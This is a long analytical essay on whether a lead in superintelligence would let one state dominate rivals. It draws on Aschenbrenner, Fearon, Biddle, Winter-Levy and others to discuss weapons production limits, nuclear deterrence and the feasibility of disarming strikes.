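Suppose an American superintelligence designs an interceptor that could shoot down almost any missile. Engineers would first have to test whether it worked. AI could save them a lot of time by simulating thousands of variants and running laboratories day and night. But a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on, so engineers would still have to burn any new propellant and measure the results.

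The complete weapon would then need testing. If testers want to be 95% confident that it works at least 99 times in 100, they need about 300 firings in a row without a failure, because

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Better engineering makes a clean run more likely but doesn't shorten it. With enough prototypes and test ranges, crews could fire all 300 within weeks, or a government could rely on simulations and accept the risk. Even unlimited test firings wouldn't reproduce a real enemy with its own decoys and plans. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point about disarming strikes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

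The next step, building factories, is probably the slowest for any weapon a country needs in large numbers. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Raising output a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years if factories doubled every year and a little over three years if they doubled every four months. Britain's aircraft production suggests that converting civilian factories would be quicker, but even during a world war that took four years. Robots could build later factories, but only after existing workers and machines had built the first robots.

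Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the rate of resupply would limit even an army with AGI, because hardly any weapon survives for long on a modern battlefield. *Last Rounds?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies seven critical munitions that American forces used heavily in the 2026 war against Iran and would also need in large numbers for a war in the western Pacific. Allies compete for the output of the same factories, and the main missiles that intercept ballistic missiles have no good substitute.

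AI might save the most time in training. Preparing a human crew takes months, while a copy of a trained model is ready almost at once. Doctrine, the rules for how a force fights and who may order it to fire, is harder to speed up because people have to agree to it. *Humanity's Last Order*, an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), predicts that AI will control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030 and that any force keeping humans in the loop will lose. A commander who believed this could skip much of the training, but would have to give up control. CNAS (2026) expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, because an enemy might compromise the system or the system might pursue the wrong objective.

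Politicians would also have to approve the money and the sites, and decide whether to use the weapon. AI could draft the plans and legislation in an afternoon, but it couldn't make a legislature vote for them. Still, a frightened government can move quickly. In 1917, three months after America entered the First World War, Congress approved an unprecedented $640 million for an aircraft programme.

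Faster science also makes weapons obsolete sooner. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines. The leader's own weapons would fall behind its research just as quickly. The leader would have to stop improving a design and build it, which makes sense if the result is still much better than anything the enemy has.

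Hacking can avoid most of these steps. It needs no factories or ammunition, and an AI that finds a flaw can also write and carry out the attack. That makes hacking the best candidate for turning a lead of a few months into a military advantage. Weisiger agrees that AGI might outperform people most in this field, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. He points out that AGI could not reliably get into systems that aren't connected to outside networks, and that Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society by hacking despite every incentive to do so. However, Russia's hackers are human, so their record may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do.

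### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead wins wars is the defeat of Iraq in 1991. An attacker facing entrenched defenders would normally want three to five times as many troops, but the American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner notes that the coalition's technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights, was not "godlike". He infers that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be enough to win a war.

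The political scientist Stephen Biddle explained the same result differently in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He argued that coalition losses were so low because superior technology interacted with Iraqi mistakes. The coalition suffered fewer than one death for every 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Technology alone was not enough to explain this, because US Marines in much older tanks also lost very few men.

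The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, often piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The loose sand couldn't stop a modern shell, and it showed the Americans where to aim. Many units also failed to post lookouts far enough forward to warn them of an attack. American crews with thermal sights could see through a sandstorm and hit these tanks before the Iraqis knew they were there. Biddle used computer simulations of one battle, 73 Easting, to separate the effects of Iraqi errors and American technology. American losses rose sharply when he corrected the errors but kept the technology, and they also rose when he kept the errors but removed key American technology.

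If Aschenbrenner's reading is right, a gap of 20 to 30 years is enough to win a conventional war easily against almost anyone. On Biddle's account, the gap mainly makes mistakes more damaging, so an army that digs in properly and keeps watch would lose far less. China's armed forces studied the Gulf War closely and reformed partly in response to it, so they are unlikely to repeat Iraq's errors.

Weisiger similarly argues that an attacker, however intelligent, cannot reason its way around a well-prepared defence. A sensible opponent also avoids being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will on average win as often as they lose, even against a superintelligence. In war, the best available plan may still be a gamble. When Germany attacked France through the Ardennes in 1940, a faster Allied response could have cut off its army. Weisiger adds that innovations provoke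 countermeasures, such as the jamming and simple netting that both sides now use against drones in Ukraine.

These arguments are strongest when both sides fight in broadly the same way. A superintelligence might invent weapons with no known defence, and the enemy would need time to find one. Biddle's own theory could also favour the country with the superintelligence, because every human army makes some mistakes and a superintelligence might find and exploit errors that a human opponent would miss. The Gulf War doesn't settle how large that effect would be, since both armies were human.

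### Whether AI can do the work of adoption

AI might be able to redesign the workplaces that use it, which electricity could not do for factories. An AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records. Aschenbrenner expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that can join a company much like a new employee, without the company reorganising around it. Much of the delay that Ding and Dafoe describe came from a shortage of skilled people, which copies of an AI engineer could remove. A country that adopted AI quickly might also improve it quickly, as RAND's growth model assumes.

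The Remote Labor Index is probably the most direct test of whether AI can be such a worker. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

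A client would still have to check everything, because most of the results would not be good enough. If a professional charges $1,000 and the client hires one whenever the agent fails, the agent saves an average of $413 per project in professional fees. Using the agent is worthwhile only if running it and checking its work cost less than that in total. In October 2025, those costs would have had to be below $25. At this rate of improvement, AI could soon be worth using for a large share of remote work, but these projects are self-contained, unlike reorganising a hospital or a navy.

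People are adopting AI far faster than factories adopted electric motors. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, around a seventh of the world's population. Estimates of business adoption depend heavily on the survey question. In the autumn of 2025, roughly one in ten American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025) found that 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but nearly two thirds had not begun to scale it across the organisation. Both surveys are a year old and adoption has probably risen since, but they show that regular use can be much more widespread than reorganisation.

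AI's effect on American productivity is still hard to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Axios reported that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, but consumer spending and investment in building AI drove the upward revision to that figure. So there is clearer evidence that America is spending a lot on AI than that AI has made its workers much more productive.

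These figures are evidence against the idea that better models turn into economic power within months, but they can't rule out a sudden change later. Fable 5.2 came out after the quarter ended, and companies may gain much more from an AI that can do a whole job than from one that needs help with half of it. Even such an AI would not remove delays caused by construction, regulation or distrust.

If AI cut the time it takes to transform an economy and its armed forces from decades to two years, a follower nine months behind would have comparable AI for the last fifteen months. This assumes that the lag doesn't grow and that the leader doesn't use its head start to stop the follower. America would have far more computing power to run its AI workers, but China has the larger manufacturing base, which would matter more for building robots, drones and interceptors.

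## What nuclear deterrence stops a stronger state from doing

Suppose the United States gets superintelligence first, builds its robot factories in time, and ends up with conventional forces that China could not beat. China would still have nuclear missiles. A superintelligence might find a way to disable them, but assume for now that it doesn't, and that enough missiles would survive any attack to destroy several American cities. It is then unclear what the United States could do to China with its lead.

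### The power to hurt

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, distinguished between taking something by force and making its owner hand it over by threatening to hurt him. An invader once had to defeat an army before it could inflict serious harm on the civilians behind it, so a country with a strong army could keep its cities fairly safe. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that a state with nuclear weapons can hurt the enemy's population without winning any battles first.

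Schelling's point about the nuclear revolution was that even a state whose army has lost can destroy the winner's cities. James Fearon, in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks people still misunderstand this and associate the revolution with the size of the explosions. Even if American drones were destroying Chinese divisions every hour, Los Angeles would be no safer from Chinese nuclear weapons.

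A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was that a government can instead raise the chance of a nuclear war starting unintentionally, by putting its forces on alert or sending troops somewhere the fighting might get out of hand. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

### From a wrestling match to an auction

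Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A strong wrestler can beat a weaker one even if he cares less about winning. He says a serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, or by using a few nuclear weapons. The side willing to go further wins, and a country can keep bidding even when it is losing on the battlefield.

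A simple calculation shows what limits the bids. Say that a government gains $V$ if its opponent backs down rather than itself, and loses $C$ in a nuclear war. If standing firm brings a probability $p$ of nuclear war and otherwise makes the opponent give in, it is worth doing as long as

$$(1-p)V - pC > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{V}{V+C}$$

The figures below are invented, and only the ratio of $V$ to $C$ matters.

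| Government and what it wants | $V$ | $C$ | Highest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker state, to survive | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Stronger state, to conquer it | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Stronger state, if it could halve the damage to itself | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Stronger state, if it could cut the damage by 90% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Weaker state, to keep a remote island | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Stronger state, to take the island | 2 | 100 | 2% |

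Tanks, drones and GDP don't appear in the formula. The leading state's wealth might help it indirectly, by paying for defences that lower $C$, but a richer country also has more to lose in a nuclear war. If both governments knew each other's limits, the one with the lower limit would back down at once. In practice they have to guess, so a war neither side wants can still happen. Fearon thinks the danger is greatest where both sides care intensely about the dispute, and gives Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples.

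His main example of a weak state that can outbid strong ones is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been basically helpless against a determined major power unless another one protected it. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself. America has thousands more warheads, but they haven't made an invasion any safer, and Kim Jong Un hasn't given up his own. Kim plausibly cares more about staying in power than anyone else cares about removing him.

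Nuclear weapons may be only part of the reason that North Korea is safe. It first tested one in 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the half-century before that. It had China as an ally, and Seoul is close enough to the border for North Korea to do terrible damage with conventional weapons, as Fearon acknowledges.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. That is ten times the gap Sytsma used to mark extreme dominance in the RAND simulations. Yet the two countries have little ability to make North Korea do anything it strongly objects to.

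If deterrence holds, a state with superintelligence could not conquer a nuclear rival or remove its government without suffering unacceptable losses, so its lead would not give it a decisive strategic advantage over the countries it is racing against. America also has nuclear weapons, so China could not conquer it even with superintelligence. Fearon intends his argument to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence, and concludes that the fear of China reaching superintelligence first is a poor reason for extreme measures.

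### How much a leader could demand

The stronger state might not want to govern China. It could leave the Chinese government in place and tell it what to do, which would be close enough to domination for most purposes.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, argue that nuclear weapons limit how far such coercion can go. A state that threatens a nuclear power's territory or regime risks a nuclear war, so it has to limit itself to lesser demands. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far better conventional forces, but it has limited leverage on issues that matter enough to Moscow. This is because Russia can always threaten to raise the risk of a nuclear war or accident.

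The bound would be higher if AI reduced the damage a rival could do without eliminating it. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute over how much such a reduction matters. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be nearly useless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate America. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that an enemy will take America's threats more seriously if it knows America would lose only two.

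Both views are compatible with the formula, which allows a much bolder policy if $C$ falls by 90%. But destroying 90% of the warheads would not reduce the damage by 90%. A rival with 600 warheads would have 60 left, and it could aim them at the 60 most valuable American targets. A government that had been planning for the loss of 20 cities would also have to trust an untested estimate.

### What deterrence doesn't protect

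Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AI to make armies better at seizing territory from states without them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He calls this "nothing particularly new in the history of military technology". He guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers once several states have it, because attackers have to cross open ground, but a country without AI would not get that benefit.

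Some of these states have a nuclear ally, but an ally's promise is weaker than a deterrent of one's own. America would run some risk of nuclear war to protect Japan, though presumably less than to protect California. Taiwan has no formal promise. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although submarines and mobile launchers would make this harder. If one side could shut down the other's military networks while keeping its own secure, that could also make a large difference, at least for a while. Taiwan seems to be where a lead in AI would matter most between America and China, because both care about it a great deal and a conventional war there might end before either had to fear for its survival.

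Nuclear powers also lose things they care about less. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and in 2024 Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region for months. Neither attacker had nuclear weapons, and neither Britain nor Russia used theirs. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) notes that a state can also use nuclear threats to deter an opponent from using its nuclear weapons, which makes the state more willing to fight with conventional forces. A leader with overwhelming conventional superiority could therefore take something small and leave the weaker side to decide whether to escalate. In the table, the weaker state gives up the island. It would be less willing to do so if it expected the leader to take more territory later, because much more than the island would then be at stake.

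Covert attacks are hard to deter for a different reason. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, observes that everyone would notice a large missile strike, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain secret. If a state doesn't know who attacked it, it doesn't know whom to threaten. A leader could use such methods to slow a rival's laboratories, but they are much less useful for extracting concessions, because a government identifies itself when it makes a demand.

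Trade pressure is applied openly, but nobody would believe a government that threatened nuclear war over a tariff. China's nuclear arsenal has not stopped the United States from restricting China's supply of advanced chips. A state with superintelligence could withhold far more, including new medicines and access to the AI itself. Such pressure can do a lot of economic harm without changing what a government does. Western sanctions imposed on Russia in 2022 hurt its economy but did not end the invasion of Ukraine. Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states as extremely mixed, "to put it very generously".

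Nuclear weapons also do little to protect a country that a rival is peacefully outgrowing, as in Davidson's scenario. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it fell apart in 1991. The causes of the collapse were largely internal, and it is hard to think of a threat against America that would have prevented it. This is probably the best historical evidence that a nuclear power can completely lose a major contest without a war, and it is the outcome Amodei had in mind when he hoped for an "eternal 1991". Even so, the United States did not gain control of Russia, which kept the weapons and now uses them to resist American pressure.

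The most serious gap in the case for deterrence may be political manipulation. Winter-Levy grants that new kinds of power could "route around" nuclear weapons. If an AI could turn most of a population, or a few key officials, against their own government, nuclear weapons would not protect that government. Fearon calls mass persuasion on that scale fanciful and expects AI propaganda to increase distrust and division instead. That fits the effects of social media propaganda so far, but people ran most of those campaigns. A superintelligence might be much better at persuasion, and there is no good way to test that in advance.

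### Whether a larger arsenal wins crises

Political scientists have tried to measure how much nuclear strength helps in disputes that stop short of war. None of their data involves superintelligence. But if even nuclear superiority gives a state little leverage over a nuclear rival, superiority in factories and drones will probably give it less leverage.

Two studies in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents. He found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional strength and for how states select themselves into crises. He also found some evidence that the political stakes affected the outcome. Kroenig argues that superiority adds to resolve because a state with more weapons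 can run greater risks, which would mean a lower $C$ in the formula.

A compellent threat demands that the target change its behaviour. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 such threats, backed by military force, between 1918 and 2001, and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. Sechser and Fuhrmann think a threat works best if the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because a state cannot take a province intact by bombing it, and using the bomb would bring a huge international backlash.

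Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) found that nuclear weapons helped a state win crises against opponents without them, but helped little or not at all when both sides had them. Downes and Glaser later reexamined the history and counted only cases in which a state had threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon unless the target changed course.

| Study | Cases | Finding |
|---|---|---|
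| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairings in 36 crises, with at least one nuclear state | A nuclear monopoly helps, but the advantage shrinks or disappears if both sides have weapons |
| Kroenig | 52 pairings in 20 crises, with nuclear weapons on both sides | The state with the larger arsenal wins more often |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | More than 200 threats, with and without nuclear weapons | Nuclear states do no better |
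| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats since 1945 | About 30% succeed |

The 2013 studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, which would not count as a successful demand. Kroenig also compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that didn't. In a 2017 book, however, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that a larger arsenal didn't help a state coerce a nuclear-armed target, which is harder to reconcile with Kroenig's result. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that such findings vary so much with the choice of cases and coding because nuclear crises don't all work the same way, so an average over them depends on which ones a researcher includes.

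Downes and Glaser make the more basic objection that nuclear weapons played no part in most of the crises that Kroenig and others counted. The samples are also small. Several of Kroenig's 52 pairings can come from a single crisis, so they are not 52 independent tests. If the ten nuclear threats were a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

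Another difficulty is selection. A government that expects to lose a confrontation will usually avoid it, so the weak states that do end up in crises tend to be the ones that care most. Downes and Glaser describe a 2023 study by Fanlo and Sukin which argues that this makes the threats of states with small arsenals more credible than those of states with large ones. Selection also means the data could miss much of what superiority achieves. If a rival quietly gives way because it fears America's AI, there is no crisis to count. Kroenig tried to correct for selection, as did Sechser and Fuhrmann, but a correction can't recover disputes that left no record.

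The three plausible successes were the American threat against Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which both sides got part of what they wanted. Japan did not know that America had the bomb. Downes and Glaser think a large nuclear advantage helps most when it surprises the target, because the target did not consider it when deciding to fight. A superintelligence could cause a similar surprise if it produced a weapon that a rival first heard about during a crisis. But Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. When both sides have large arsenals that would survive an attack, Downes and Glaser don't think having more weapons matters.

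### What second place would cost

A leader could still gain a great deal even if its rivals kept their nuclear deterrents. It could dominate countries that have no nuclear protection, win disputes over places its rivals care less about, and decide who gets access to its technology. It might be able to secretly hold back a rival's AI programme. If China were the leader, America could lose Taiwan, many of its export markets and perhaps some allies, who would start to doubt that it could protect them.

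Those are good reasons to compete hard and accept some extra risk. They don't make the contest winner-take-all, because a nuclear-armed runner-up that fell another three months behind might lose some influence or even a particular war, but not its independence.

Taiwan and Japan have more at stake. If their protector fell far behind, they might have no way to resist a superior power, so the race could well look decisive to them. But they could also build nuclear weapons instead of relying on the winner. If Fearon is right about North Korea, even a fairly small arsenal would make them dangerous to invade, and they would have a strong reason to build one if the leading state began to exploit its advantage over unprotected states.

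## Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival

Nuclear weapons protect a weaker country only if some of them would survive an attack. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says he thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy them all. He imagines sensors that can find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that enter enemy territory undetected to sabotage nuclear forces, and enough interceptors to shoot down any missiles that are still launched. For a lead of only a few months, he relies on hacking and fewer drones. He gives each idea only a sentence or so, while specialists in nuclear strategy have examined such ideas at much greater length, and many are sceptical.

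Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, describe three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could find and destroy the weapons, cut them off from the people who give the orders, or shoot down the missiles the defender fires back.

### Why stopping 99% of the weapons is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has the same chance $p$ of stopping each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of stopping all of them is $p^{100}$.

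| Chance of stopping each launcher | Chance of stopping all 100 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

To stop a launcher, the attacker has to find it, identify it correctly, keep track of it, hit it, and do all this before the crew can fire. If each of these five steps works 99.9% of the time, the attacker has a 99.5% chance of stopping any one launcher but only a 61% chance of stopping all 100.

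These calculations assume that failures are independent, which may be wrong. If all 100 launchers relied on the same software, and the attacker had a 99% chance of disabling it, the chance of complete success would be 99% instead of 37%. On average one launcher would still survive, but only because there would be a 1% chance that all 100 did. Geography can also create a shared weakness. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean, which helped the US Navy track them.

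Some countries keep several kinds of nuclear forces so that a single weakness is less likely to affect all of them. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers, and a breakthrough against one of these wouldn't necessarily work against the others. Britain has only submarines, so a breakthrough in submarine detection could expose its whole deterrent.

Weapons the attacker doesn't know about lower its chance of success. If there is a 10% chance that the defender has a secret reserve, the chance of complete success can't exceed 90%, even with perfect weapons. An attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each known launcher would have an 81% chance overall.

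The attacker could try to estimate how many launchers it has missed. If satellites find 90, spies find 80, and 72 are on both lists, the standard estimate is 100 in total. But this assumes that the two searches are independent and that no launcher is much harder to find than the rest. A government with a secret reserve would try to make those launchers harder to find.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

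Silos are the simplest targets, since the attacker knows where they are and needs only an accurate weapon that arrives in time. Submarines on patrol are probably the hardest. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and that seawater blocks radar almost completely. Modern submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. Missing even one submarine could be disastrous, because it can carry up to 200 warheads.

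AI could help track nuclear forces by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think a combination of new technologies could make it possible to continuously track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. Govind Pimpale, the blogger who proposed the operational test of a decisive strategic advantage, suggests in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large constellation of satellites could look for the wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. The satellites would catch only occasional glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once it was found.

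The drones seem to be the weak part of this plan. According to Winter-Levy, most current drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away, and covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay fairly close to home, where their navies can protect them, so some drones would have to operate in waters that the defender patrols. The defender could sabotage them, jam their signals, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

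Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. That is reassuring if research continues at roughly its present pace, but not if superintelligence speeds it up as much as Aschenbrenner expects.

If China were the leader, transparent oceans would be a particular problem for America, which keeps a much larger share of its warheads at sea than China or Russia does. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that countries could respond by putting missile submarines in lakes that enemy submarine-hunters couldn't reach. America could use Lake Superior, Russia Lake Baikal, and China Lake Qinghai.

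AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles between hiding places such as tunnels and bridges. Russia and China both rely on them. America probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can look at. China displays its launchers in parades, so there are also plenty of pictures for training a model. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) thinks AI, combined with other technologies, already lets armed forces track and destroy moving targets that they couldn't reliably follow until recently. He also thinks no technical advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find a counter.

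Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A country can hang nets over its roads, build decoy trucks, drive the real ones faster and have their crews use the radio less. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites, though this would be very provocative. It wouldn't need advanced AI for any of this, and could probably do much of it within months. New tunnels would take longer to build, and new submarines would take even longer.

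The quickest countermeasure is a higher level of alert. Pimpale's longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and that most countries have only a few missile submarines at sea. A surprise attack would therefore face far fewer hidden targets than the size of the arsenal suggests. A worried government could send more launchers and submarines out on patrol, perhaps within days. This would be expensive to keep up and would increase the risk of accidents.

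### Disabling command and control

An attacker might instead try to stop anyone from ordering a counterattack. It would have to disable every channel that could carry the order, and keep them all disabled until it had destroyed the weapons. The American nuclear command system includes more than 150 separate systems, among them warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio networks. America, Russia and China each have some command bunkers at least 700 metres down in solid rock, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI that could locate these bunkers would help little, because the hard part is destroying them.

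Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help disarm a nuclear rival, and the hardest for outsiders to judge. In 2026 the best models learned to break into well-protected simulated company networks, and Winter-Levy thinks nuclear networks almost certainly have some flaws. However, a hacker would have to stay inside such a network undetected, possibly for a long time. Testing the attack on the real network could look like the start of a war, so the hacker would have to practise on a replica, and governments keep secret the details needed to build an accurate one.

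Even completely disabling a rival's communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the national leadership. Fearon adds that the damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

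Sabotaging communications is therefore more useful as support for an attack on the weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay first published on Substack, suggests that such sabotage could delay the defender's decision by minutes or hours. The attacker would then no longer have to destroy everything at the same moment.

Defenders can respond without having AI as capable as the attacker's. Fearon recommends separating nuclear systems much more strictly from other networks, and using encryption together with printed tables of random codes. A government could also let junior commanders launch without waiting for orders, a change it could make very quickly but that would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

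### Shooting down what is left

A missile defence would have to be nearly perfect to replace a disarming strike altogether. It would need to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys, and hit every warhead, all in less than 30 minutes.

The existing American system falls far short of this. It has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of stopping a warhead, according to Pimpale's longer analysis. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96% chance of stopping it, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be 63%. The real odds are probably worse, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool the other three.

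Cost has been the main obstacle to building more interceptors. Pimpale explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an additional weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs \$1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs \$10 million, the defence loses an arms race even if it works. He argues that AI could reverse this by doing the intellectual work that makes up much of the cost of military hardware. If the interceptor's cost fell to \$100,000 and the rival's missile stayed at \$1 million, the side with the better AI could afford to keep adding interceptors.

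The example leaves out decoys. Suppose each missile releases one warhead and five decoys that the defence can't tell apart from it, and the defence fires four interceptors at each of the six objects. It then needs 24 interceptors per missile, which cost \$2.4 million even at the lower price, so it again spends more than the attacker. For the cost ratio to favour the defence, AI would have to get better at recognising decoys as well as make interceptors cheaper.

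Pimpale's evidence for the lower price is also incomplete. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, 31% to 51% of the costs would remain, making rockets two to three times cheaper. For the tenfold reduction he forecasts, AI would also have to eliminate between two thirds and four fifths of the cost of materials, components and production. He thinks much of this would be possible. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than \$100,000, although its parts cost perhaps a few thousand.

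Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But at any given moment, most of them are too far away to reach the missile in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Stopping ten fired from the same place in quick succession would take about ten times as many, since each interceptor works only once. A submarine can fire all its missiles this way.

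Pimpale estimates that AI could cut the cost of 100,000 orbiting interceptors to around \$20 billion. The estimate starts from a 1988 figure for interceptors that America never deployed, then assumes that they become about ten times cheaper and that the cost of reaching orbit falls sixteenfold. Winter-Levy mentions American discussions of spending about \$3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. The two figures cover different systems, but a gap of more than a hundredfold shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

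A rival would notice such a system before it was finished. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence, would take three years to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this estimate optimistic, but says even three years would be long enough for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the project. The rival could also switch to weapons that a missile defence can't stop. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon notes that a government could smuggle nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance.

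Missile defence is more useful when combined with a first strike. If an attacker stops 99% of launchers, and its defence then stops 90% of the missiles from the rest, only one launcher in a thousand gets a missile through. Against 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, adding the defence raises the chance of escaping retaliation from 37% to 90%. This is probably the best technical case for a disarming strike, because neither the strike nor the defence has to be close to perfect. The case is weaker against submarines, because each carries many missiles. If the attacker misses a submarine with 20 missiles, a defence that stops each missile 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of stopping them all.

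### What no computer could work out

Some of the dispute is about physics and mathematics. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that an attacker can't rely on more sensors and better computers to give a complete picture of a rival's forces. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons.

First, the data may be false, because sensors break and the enemy plants misleading information. An analyst needs a theory of what is wrong with the data to decide which to ignore, but any further data used to test that theory could also be false.

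The second reason is computational complexity, or how quickly a problem gets harder as it gets bigger. Many different situations could produce the same sensor readings. More readings rule some of them out, but the computation needed to find the one that fits can grow faster than anyone can add computers.

Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. To follow each truck, a computer has to decide which sightings belong together. There are $(20!)^2$ ways to group them, or about $6 \times 10^{36}$. Good algorithms avoid checking every grouping, but no known algorithm for matching three or more sets of sightings is both fast and certain to find the best match in every case.

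Lin mentions two ways around this. The results apply to the worst case, and the situations a commander actually faces may be easier. An approximate answer can also take far less computing than the best one. Neither is very reassuring to someone planning a disarming strike, because the defender will try to create the worst case, and a nearly right answer could miss a submarine.

Geist's argument is less conclusive than a law of physics. Complexity theory describes how difficulty grows as a problem gets larger, and a country with a handful of submarines at sea may not present a very large problem, unless decoys and false alarms enlarge it. Winter-Levy is sceptical of disarming strikes but isn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

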